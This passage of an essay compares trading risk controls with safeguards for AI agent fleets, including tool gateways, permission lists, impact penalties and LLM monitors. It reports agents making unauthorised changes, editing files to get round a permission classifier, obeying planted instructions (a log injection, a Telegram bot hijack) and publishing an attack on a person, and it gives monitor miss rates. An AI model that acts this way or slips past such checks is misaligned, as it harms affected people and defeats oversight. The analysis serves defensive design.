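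Researchers also use "budget" for resources other than money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's budget as limits on tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), delay, money and energy. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, proposes separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk that a change breaks a rule. Software can count the first three exactly. Only the risk budget concerns harm directly, and it requires an estimate of how likely each change is to break a rule and a threshold that each operator must calibrate.

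A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, and its usefulness depends on how quickly somebody notices a problem. If agents can take r actions an hour and people need t hours to stop them, the agents can take at most r × t actions in the meantime. In the SEC's example of a faulty algorithm, a limit of ten orders a second would have reduced the total from $720m to $7.2m. If accounting agents can change 20 suppliers' bank details an hour and a supervisor notices the error after half an hour, at most ten suppliers are affected. But the limit has to cover the whole fleet. Dakota applies its rate limits to each access key, so a company that gave 200 agents a key each would multiply the permitted rate by 200.

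Rate limits work well for containing a repeated error that somebody can detect, but they don't prevent a single e-mail from disclosing 40 home addresses.

### Permission lists by tool and record

A list of the tools an agent may use and the records it may reach is the counterpart of the ban on trading certain instruments. Such a list makes some harms impossible, however many steps the agent takes. An agent with no access to payroll files can't copy them into an e-mail, although it might find the same information somewhere else. The developers interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* use several versions of this control. One team's agent can read a live system and write bug reports for engineers but can't change the system. Another team's agent has the same access rights as the employee using it.

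Banning an instrument is simple because every order names it. A tool call names the tool, but the same tool can often do both harmless and harmful things. Permission to run any command on a database, for example, includes permission to delete the supplier table. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes, so a company that relies on them is trusting the provider to describe the tool accurately. The paper also describes stricter systems that check each call against a policy, including one that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

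Even a well-enforced list of tools would not have prevented the unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" e-mail, but Alice has sent two e-mails with that subject. The agent may use the forwarding tool, and its instructions tell it to ask when a request is ambiguous. The models made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks like this one, and made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs on the other tasks. Across all tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. The researchers designed the tasks as traps and counted breaches of authority whether or not they would have done harm, so the rates don't show how often agents would make such changes in an ordinary office.

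The researchers detected these breaches by specifying, for each task, which records and fields the agent could change and whether it could contact anyone outside the organisation. Software with the same specification could block every unauthorised change. But the researchers built their tasks from 47 templates and knew what each request meant. A company would need a new specification for nearly every request, and someone would have to work it out from the same ambiguous sentence that misled the agent. A trader's permission to deal in bank shares, by contrast, can stay the same for thousands of orders.

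### Attempts to measure side effects in general

A general measure of how much an action changes the world would make many of these lists unnecessary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalising agents for side effects and for getting into positions where they could easily cause them. Over the next five years, researchers developed several impact measures, mostly for simple simulated agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. These measures reduce the reward when an action has a large impact.

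Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the situations an agent can no longer bring about:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't, so the formula gives the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

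Suppose the accounts department's world has only four states: the supplier table and its backup both exist, only the table does, only the backup does, or neither does. An agent can delete either one, restore the table from the backup or make a new backup from the table. Deleting the table scores 0, because the agent can restore it and still reach all four states. If an agent then deletes the backup, three of the four states become unreachable and the score is 0.75. Deleting the backup first gives the same result. Relative reachability detects this combination without a special rule, but a running total of small harms missed it.

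But the same measure can score a harmless e-mail as high as a serious data leak. Adding one more fact to this world, whether a supplier has received a particular e-mail, brings the number of states to eight. Nobody can unsend the e-mail, so sending it makes four of them unreachable and scores 0.5, whether it is a routine confirmation or has an attachment with 40 home addresses. The designer could list more states for the leak, but the score would then depend on the designer's judgment of how bad the leak is.

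The choice of baseline also caused problems. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one simulation, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the agent compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own work. In another simulation, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems in their simulations by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and projecting the later consequences of both.

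Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Their agent has a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, and it pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue those goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and Qᵢ is how much of goal i the agent could still achieve afterwards. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. Suppose the agent has two auxiliary goals and could still achieve 10 points on each after doing nothing. An action that earns a reward of 1 leaves the first at 10 and cuts the second to 4. The penalty is 6, which is 0.3 of the 20 points achievable after doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments,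 the adjusted reward is 1 − 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.8.

The auxiliary goals did not have to resemble anything people cared about, and five randomly generated ones were enough to produce cautious behaviour. But in one test the basic version of the method failed to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch, because disabling it made little difference until a later step. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to a larger game with a single auxiliary goal, because learning from random goals would have taken far too much data.

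*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why success in games might not carry over. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a motorway. Where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, a strict penalty stops the agent from acting at all, and a lenient one lets harmful effects through. The paper's most damaging objection is that someone must still specify which effects are bad. Osogami adds that these measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, which is rarely possible outside simple simulations. A company can't list the states of a supplier's trust or a volunteer's reputation the way it can list those of a small database.

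Later work on language models keeps the idea of a penalty but gets the scores from other models. In the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, several overseers score each action the agent is considering, along with a safe default. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and the default's, and the agent picks the action with the highest usefulness after subtracting λ times the penalty. After each step, the software adjusts λ:

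new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate the company will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If both α and η are 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The agent becomes more cautious whenever it causes more than one violation in ten steps.

Overman and Bayati tested this on a text adventure game whose choices carry labels for ethical violations such as theft and deception. Without oversight, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. With a target of 5%, they fell to 6.2% and 39.5. The method also kept violations close to their targets in an experiment with coding agents.

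The method controls how often violations happen, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also requires somebody to recognise each violation soon afterwards. In a fleet making 144,000 tool calls an hour, a target of one violation per thousand calls would allow 144 violations an hour, whether they were misspelt names or leaked payroll files.

### When a count limits harm

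A cap on the number of actions limits total harm when each action has a known worst case. If each action can do at most m units of harm, and the harms add up, then n actions can do at most n × m. Trading firms get m from their cap on order value. A company with agents can sometimes create a similar maximum by narrowing what an agent may do.

For example, the accounts department could limit the fleet to five changes of supplier bank details a day, and to one payment of up to $10,000 to each new account until an employee has phoned the supplier. One day's changes could then misdirect at most $50,000. The department could also replace the general e-mail tool with one that sends only a standard confirmation, without attachments, to the address on file. A cap of 500 of these messages a day would limit harm fairly well, but the same cap on ordinary e-mails would limit only the number sent. For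 harms that don't simply add up, separating permissions is more reliable than counting actions. If the agents that can delete supplier records can't reach the backups, and no other agent can delete the backups, the fleet can't destroy both.

These restrictions make an agent safer but less flexible, because each one removes some of the judgement that made it more useful than ordinary software. RTS 6 also limits flexibility when it requires firms to start an algorithm on a limited number of instruments and venues. A trading firm that later adds another share can measure its orders in the same way as before, but a company that gives an agent another tool has to work out the worst case again, and for some tools it won't be able to. For example, a cap of one blog post a day would still have let an agent publish the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

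## The control point that every order must pass

A limit on payments or steps holds only if every action passes through the software that applies it. Two features of markets make this fairly easy for trading firms. First, an order is a message with fixed fields, such as the instrument, price and quantity, so one program can read every order. Second, an exchange takes orders only from its members. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that US law requires an exchange to refuse membership to any firm that is not a registered broker or dealer. Everyone else has to trade through a broker, under an identifier that the market assigns to the broker. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier.

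Exchange membership alone did not guarantee that anything checked the orders, and a broker could be liable for trades it didn't know about. One 2009 estimate put naked access, the unfiltered trading that most worried the SEC, at 38% of average daily volume in the US stock market.

Alternative trading systems match orders as exchanges do but can admit subscribers who are not brokers. The SEC's first draft of the Market Access Rule also did not cover these subscribers' orders. After several respondents objected, the SEC made the broker that operates such a system responsible for checking those orders.

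### Direct and exclusive control

The rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. Only the broker's own staff may change the settings, for example to raise a customer's credit limit during the day, and they must be able to monitor the controls in real time. The broker may buy the software from another company, as long as that company is independent of the customer. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of the checks would be "policing itself".

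Some respondents wanted brokers to be able to rely on assurances from customers who were themselves registered brokers, but the SEC allowed much less. A broker may hand over certain regulatory checks, such as whether the final customer is barred from trading a security, to another broker that knows that customer better. It must first investigate the other broker and sign a contract, then keep reviewing its work, and it remains responsible if the checks fail. It may not hand over the credit and capital limits. The SEC had seen the danger in 2009, when Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3m after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits.

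Article 20 of the European Commission's RTS 6 imposes a similar duty on firms that give clients direct access to a venue. Clients' orders must always pass through the firm's pre-trade controls, even if the clients run their own checks. The firm may use controls built by a third party or by the venue, but only the firm may set or change the limits.

By this standard, an instruction in an agent's prompt never to pay more than $10,000 is not a control, because it works only if the model obeys it. A cap in the payment software would qualify if the agent, the model's supplier and the employee who assigned the work were all unable to raise it.

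Article 12(3) also requires the firm to be able to trace each order to its algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. Article 21 requires a unique code for each client with direct access, and for that client's desks and traders. If clients pass their access on to their own clients, the firm must be able to tell the resulting order streams apart, although it need not know who is behind them. These codes let a firm cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the others.

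### Where Knight Capital's checks were missing

Knight Capital checked its orders too early, before they reached its router. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a customer's order first went through Knight's customer interface and order management system, both of which had controls against erroneous orders. The router, called SMARS, then split the order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Knight had no adequate check on what left the router. Comparing the orders coming out with those going in would have exposed the fault, since the router kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled.

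The fault began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched that function on. The function was originally designed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not retest the function. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

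The unwanted shares collected in the account with the unenforced $2m limit, which Knight called the 33 Account. Because that account also held positions from several other sources, staff who saw the total rising couldn't quickly tell where the new positions came from. Knight lacked both a final check on orders before they reached the market and a usable record of which system had caused each trade. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

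Gaps in coverage are still common enough for FINRA to list them among its 2026 findings. Some brokers rely on several separate control systems and never consider them together. A customer with ten connections, each capped at 100 messages a second, can then send 1,000 a second without breaching any cap. Other brokers exempt certain types of order from their price checks, or let an exchange set their limits and so give up exclusive control. These gaps exist even though every order needs a responsible member, which suggests that complete coverage will be much harder where there is none.

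### An agent's many routes

An agent can reach the outside world by many routes. Of the 30 prominent agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 20 could use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The five browser agents clicked, typed and navigated on web pages, and four others edited files and ran commands directly on a computer. In a survey described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 56% of organisations said their agents worked with internal applications, 49% with online software services and 44% with cloud infrastructure.

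An agent in the accounts department could change a supplier's bank details by calling the supplier-database tool, logging in to the accounting website through a browser with an employee's password, or writing a script that changes the database directly. If it didn't have permission to do any of these, it could ask another agent that did. Reid and colleagues call this last case a "confused deputy", in which the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction and carries it out. A check on the database tool would stop only the first of these routes.

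New routes can also appear while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent create a new chat connection, through which it accepted messages from an attacker's Telegram bot. A trading algorithm can't join a new exchange because of something it reads.

### How a tool gateway handles a call

The closest counterpart to a broker's pre-trade check is a tool gateway, a program that sits between agents and their tools. MCP makes a gateway easier to build. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that every tool call under the protocol uses the same method, whichever agent makes it, so a single gateway can handle them all. Several companies already offer gateways, and *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven.

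Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a detailed design for agents that manage cloud servers. It assumes that an attacker may have taken complete control of the agent, so no safeguard can depend on the model behaving well. In the accounts department, the same design would handle a change of bank details as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool's name and arguments, in this case a supplier's number and a new bank account. The agent has no password for the supplier database.
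2. The gateway checks one credential that identifies the agent and another that identifies the employee it is working for. It exchanges them for a narrower credential that names both and permits only what both are allowed to do.
3. The gateway sends these details to a policy engine, a program that applies the company's written rules, including any limits on steps or spending. The engine allows the call, refuses it or holds it for an employee's approval. An approval covers only that exact call and expires if nobody uses it.
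4. If the call may go ahead, the gateway forwards it to the tool, which logs in to the database with a password the agent never sees. The database applies rules of its own, in case the gateway's rules contain a mistake.
5. The gateway treats the tool's reply as untrusted, because it might contain planted instructions. It can remove formatting that attackers often use to hide them, and it labels the text with its source.
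6. The gateway records the call and the decision.

The gateway also keeps a digital fingerprint of each tool's description. Agents read these descriptions to decide how to use a tool, so a malicious supplier could get a harmless tool approved and later add instructions to its description. If the fingerprint changes, the gateway blocks the tool until someone reviews it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that the gateway hold a signed record of what a session is allowed to do and narrow those permissions each time an agent hands work to a sub-agent. If an agent that can edit supplier records starts a sub-agent to look for duplicate invoices, the sub-agent might receive permission only to read. The gateway also refuses any action it can't record.

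*Bounded Agents* makes the strongest argument for gateways, which is that a model can't get round one by producing different text. An action the gateway hasn't admitted never reaches its target system, and as with an order over a trading limit, the reason for the request makes no difference. This part of the trading model transfers well, but the evidence is still mostly reasoning from the gateway's design. Podala Narasimha doesn't report how many attacks the gateway stops or how much it slows agents down.

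### What a gateway sees but can't interpret

A gateway works best when a harmful request looks harmful. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an attacker plants an instruction in a server's log to free capacity by cutting the checkout service to zero copies. If an agent reads the log and obeys, the gateway checks the argument in the agent's request and blocks it because the value is zero. A rule that checked only the tool's name would have let the request through, because agents are allowed to change the number of copies.

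Bank details are harder to check because no account number is wrong in itself. The gateway can detect that a call changes a supplier's account and hold it for approval, but the number doesn't show whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a thief. Podala Narasimha accepts this limit, writing that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise".

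A common protocol does not give tool calls a common meaning either. According to *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), MCP treats tools as black boxes and leaves access control to each tool. One payment tool might take amounts in dollars and another in cents, so a rule that blocks any number above 10,000 would cap the first at $10,000 and the second at $100. The company has to write and maintain rules for each tool, whereas a trading firm can apply the same calculation to every share order.

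Browsers and code are the hardest to check. A gateway may receive only the screen position of an agent's click, and would have to determine from the page whether the click opened a menu or sent a payment. Like Knight's router, a tool that runs scripts can turn one approved request into thousands of unchecked actions. Podala Narasimha proposes running such code in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no passwords and normally no internet connection. A script can then sort 3,000 supplier records, but the agent has to go back to the gateway to change them in the live database.

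### Tying an action to an agent and a person

An equivalent of Article 12(3) is feasible inside one company. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own lasting identifier, different even from those of other copies of the same agent, and linking it to a named owner. They consider the technology for this to be mature.

Many companies have yet to adopt it. In the survey that Help Net Security describes, published as Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 36% of organisations gave agents their own identities, 43% used shared service accounts, 31% let agents act under an employee's identity and 12% were unsure how their agents were identified. The figures overlap because many organisations use several methods. 68% could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300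 security executives, fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were and what those agents could access. Aembit and Okta sell identity software and benefit from such findings, but the respondents had little reason to exaggerate how little they knew.

Shared accounts cause the same confusion as Knight's 33 Account. If 200 agents use one login, the database's log shows that an agent used it to change a supplier's bank details, but not which agent or which employee it was working for. The company might have to suspend all 200 to be sure of stopping the right one.

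Identifying agents to outsiders is harder. Under one method, Web Bot Auth, the sender signs each web request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a registered public key. Among the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable identifying text and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. For 21 agents, the index found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. The index appeared in February 2026, so adoption may have grown since.

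A valid signature also proves less than a trading firm's records do. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, just as it can use a person's password. A signature showing that a request came from ChatGPT Agent does not by itself identify the user behind it.

Exchanges can require identifiers because they assign them and can turn away anyone without one. No organisation can do this for all agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues observe that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody does so for agents that people run on their own computers. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had a name and an account, but he could not trace its operator from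 either.

### Closing the routes around the gateway

A gateway checks only the calls that reach it. MCP does not require a safety check before a tool call, according to *Governed MCP*, and an agent that controls the program it runs in could skip one. The company itself has to close any route that bypasses the gateway. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent's computer can connect only to the gateway, the model and the service that looks up internet addresses. This still leaves one route open, because the agent sends what it reads to the model's provider.

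How well a company can close the remaining routes depends on who controls the system each route leads to. The company can set its own supplier database to reject any request that doesn't come through the gateway, much as an exchange controls access to its market. For an outside service that requires a login, such as a bank's website, it can keep the password where agents can't reach it. That protection fails if an employee gives an agent the password to save time.

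A public website may accept a form from anyone, so the company must either block the site or let agents use it through a gateway that may not be able to interpret the page. When an agent writes to a supplier's agent, the gateway can check the outgoing message but not what the supplier's agent does with it. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies sign records of their own agents' actions and link those records through a shared identity system. The linked records would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but only among companies that agreed to take part.

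None of this requires new science, since companies have long restricted employees' network access and passwords. A company whose agents need only a few internal tools could probably achieve nearly complete coverage. Coverage gets harder with every website, script and outside agent the company adds, and much of agents' usefulness comes from these. Banks and large online platforms could make it easier by refusing requests from agents without a registered owner, at least for payments and other actions that pass through them. But a bank would still have no control over e-mail or blog posts.

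Until somebody imposes such a requirement, a missing connection is also harder to notice than it is in trading. An exchange rejects orders from an algorithm that isn't routed through an exchange member, so the firm finds out at once. If a company forgets to route an agent through its gateway, the agent keeps working, and no failure alerts the company to the mistake.

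## Real-time alarms and the problem of defining abnormal behaviour

An algorithm's orders can each pass every pre-trade check and still have a combined effect nobody intended, so firms also have to monitor their algorithms as they run. Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading, for as long as it is sending orders. The firm must look for signs of disorderly trading across all the markets and products it trades. Its systems must alert staff within five seconds of an event to help them identify "unanticipated" activity.

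Knight Capital lost more than $460m in 45 minutes, an average of about $10m a minute, or $850,000 every five seconds. An alert that met the five-second deadline would have arrived while the loss was still small.

Software could raise alerts about agents just as quickly. The 200 agents in the accounts department make 200 tool calls in five seconds, and if they are all repeating the same mistake, stopping them after those five seconds would prevent most of the damage. But an e-mail with the wrong attachment has already been sent by the time the alert appears, so some developers of coding agents run their monitors before an action, when the monitor can still block it.

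Wherever the monitor runs, it needs a way to identify abnormal activity. Article 16 sets a deadline for alerts but doesn't list the signs of disorderly trading. A firm can recognise activity as unanticipated only if it has some record of what it anticipated.

### How a trading firm learns what to expect

Most of that record comes from testing and change control, which Articles 5 to 11 cover. Suppose a firm builds an algorithm that buys shares in small orders over a day. In the separate test environment, it sends 50 to 200 orders an hour and never holds more than $3m of shares. The firm can then set an alarm at 300 orders an hour or $4m in holdings. The tests must also show that the algorithm keeps working in stressed markets and that the firm can switch it off.

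Conformance tests check that the algorithm interacts properly with the venue's order-matching system and correctly processes the data it receives. The firm must repeat them when the venue makes a material change to its systems. The annual stress test, at twice the peak volume of the previous six months, covers the firm's controls as well as its algorithms. Testing the controls matters because a faulty algorithm may produce a surge of messages, and a monitor that slows down under that load would raise its alert late.

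A person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment in advance. The firm must tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance staff and the risk managers about any change to how its systems work. It must also record what changed in the software, when, who made the change and who approved it. If the algorithm starts sending 400 orders an hour on Tuesday, staff can check these records to see whether somebody altered it on Monday.

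ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It suggests retesting after a firm changes the decision rules, adds a market, replaces an outside supplier or data feed, or retrains a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

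Firms can also use their order limits to raise alarms. ESMA (2026) strongly recommends "soft blocks", which alert a trader when an order comes close to a limit. For example, a desk with a $5m cap on each order might set a soft block at $4m. Several soft blocks in a row should alert the monitoring staff. ESMA expects firms to count how often each pre-trade control triggers and to use the counts when they revise the thresholds.

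Alarms can still miss faults, since markets can behave in ways the tests did not cover. But an algorithm's activity consists of orders and cancellations with prices, quantities and times, so software can measure how far that activity departs from the record.

### Why tests tell a company less about its agents

A company can copy much of this procedure. The accounts department could give its agents a copy of the supplier database and a mailbox of invented invoices, check that every tool responds correctly, and then double the traffic. It could also set numerical alarms. If the fleet normally changes about 20 suppliers' bank details a day, an alarm at 40 would catch an agent that was changing every supplier's details by mistake. But if a thief got one account changed, the total would rise only to 21, which is too close to normal to set off the alarm. Numerical alarms would also miss the e-mail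 with 40 home addresses, because it can have the same length, recipient and time of day as a routine confirmation.

Agents' work also varies more than a trading algorithm's. A supplier can write anything in an e-mail, including a request that the company never thought to test. Even the same e-mail can lead to different actions each time, because language models usually generate text partly at random. An agent that passes a test once might therefore fail it later.

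Detecting rare errors requires a very large sample. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. A test of 1,000 actions would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time, and the agent would look safe. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 test actions without a harmful one. That result would apply only to work that resembled the tests.

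Companies with far more experience of testing have the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will inevitably appear only in the full range of real use, and describes a way to find them from how users respond. This is a sensible way to improve the record, but it can find a failure only after at least one user has experienced it.

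Trading rules account for the same limitation by requiring cautious limits and closer monitoring when a firm introduces an algorithm. OpenAI's restricted internal use served a similar purpose, and I think this part of the trading model is well worth copying. A company could start with five agents and 50 suppliers, and add more as its record of real behaviour grew.

That record loses much of its value if the model changes. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that most trading controls assume an algorithm behaves consistently between validations. They describe a hypothetical hedge fund that relies on a supplier's language model to interpret news. When the supplier upgrades the model, the fund's pattern of returns could change without setting off any alerts, because no single component is broken. Under ESMA's suggestions, the upgrade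 would be a reason to retest, but the fund has to know about it. A company with agents could ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and notice of any replacement, but it would still have to repeat its tests for each replacement.

Trading firms face these problems too, since some already use generative AI and other machine learning to produce the signals that their algorithms act on. ESMA tells them to consider the risks of such signals when they design their pre-trade controls. But the resulting order still has a price and a quantity, whatever produced the signal. Aldridge and Krawciw's own proposal for detecting changes in behaviour also depends on such numbers. It tracks the covariance between a system's decisions and their costs, a measure of how closely the two move together, and compares it with the level at validation. The method works without access to the model's internals,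 but it needs a cost for each decision, which most e-mails lack.

### How deployed monitors work and how often they fail

Since developers can't define normal behaviour numerically for most agents, they have started using language models to judge individual actions. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now offer monitors that approve or block actions in place of the user.

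Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those inside its project without a check. A language model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow or block most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so these can't influence its decision. It doesn't receive the tools' output either, because this may contain planted instructions.

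OpenAI's version runs the coding agent in a sandbox. A separate agent reviews the coding agent's requests to act outside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Both companies have published error rates, and Anthropic added more results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested Anthropic's monitor in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), using tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not.

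| Source | Actions tested | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic | 1,053 prompts replaced with a dangerous command | 11% | not measured |
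| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 9.7% | not measured |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests that users had approved | not measured | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | 160 ambiguous actions that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% may be the most relevant of these figures because it comes from real mistakes, but it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the actions from cases that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. A monitor might also find those harder to catch.

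The test with 1,053 commands measured something easier. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

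Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

Results against deliberate attacks depend heavily on which attacks are used. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never received, fell from 12% to 7%. In a Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models with planted instructions succeeded while the monitor was on. But only 0.09% succeeded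 without it, so the test is much stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the monitor's effectiveness.

Trębacz and colleagues used invented cases because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. For their 0.9% figure, they counted every user-approved request as harmless, although they also say users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them. Some of the monitor's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

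Ji and colleagues found much higher error rates, which they attribute to their deliberately ambiguous tasks rather than to any mistake in Anthropic's figures. They also found that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because the agents had edited project files. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, the agents tended to edit the relevant file instead, with the same effect. When these edits are counted, the monitor missed 81% of the harmful actions.

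Anthropic has strengthened its monitor since that test, which Ji and colleagues published in April 2026. The monitors change so often that any error rate may soon be out of date. When Anthropic compared its monitor with OpenAI's in August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before and that the results might already have changed.

### 600 alerts to find five harmful actions

A monitor can have low error rates and still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 60,000 of the accounts fleet's tool calls each day change a record or send something out, and six of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise an average of 5.4 correct alerts and about 600 false ones a day.

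If n is the number of actions, h the number of harmful ones, c the share of these that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = (h × c) / (h × c + (n − h) × f)

For the accounts department, this is 5.4 / (5.4 + 599.9), or 0.9%. Someone who read every alert would find about one harmful action per 112 alerts. The monitor could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions if half the alerts were to be real.

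Anthropic's published rates would give a better result, though they come from coding and might not hold for invoices. A monitor that caught 83% of harmful actions and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones would give the department about 240 false alerts and five real ones a day, so 2% of alerts would be real. The first stage alone would flag 8.5% of harmless actions, or about 5,100 a day. The second stage would remove more than 4,800 of these false alerts, but it would also miss one more harmful action about every day and a half.

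The problem also appears on a much smaller scale. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, and human reviewers rejected all 31 findings produced by an automatic checker. Qi and colleagues list runtime monitoring for rare events among the open problems for agents.

Trading firms can partly avoid this problem because a serious fault usually repeats. Each faulty order is limited in size, so an alarm can wait until several have accumulated. Knight's router made thousands of unwanted executions for each customer order, and an alarm that detected only half of them would still have gone off almost at once. A monitor also has many chances to catch an agent that makes the same mistake with 300 suppliers, but it has only one chance to catch a single leaked e-mail.

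A company can raise the share of alerts that are real by sending fewer harmless actions to the monitor. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. If the accounts department could make the same reduction, 4,320 actions a day would reach its monitor. Assuming that all six harmful actions were among them, the monitor would raise about 43 false alerts and five real ones, so 11% of alerts would be real. That assumption matters because any harmful action that the company wrongly treats as safe gets no check, as happened with the file edits in the test by Ji and colleagues.

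An alert also takes up less time if nobody has to read it. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. In OpenAI's sample, the monitor denied seven of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A false alarm may therefore delay a coding agent by only a few seconds.

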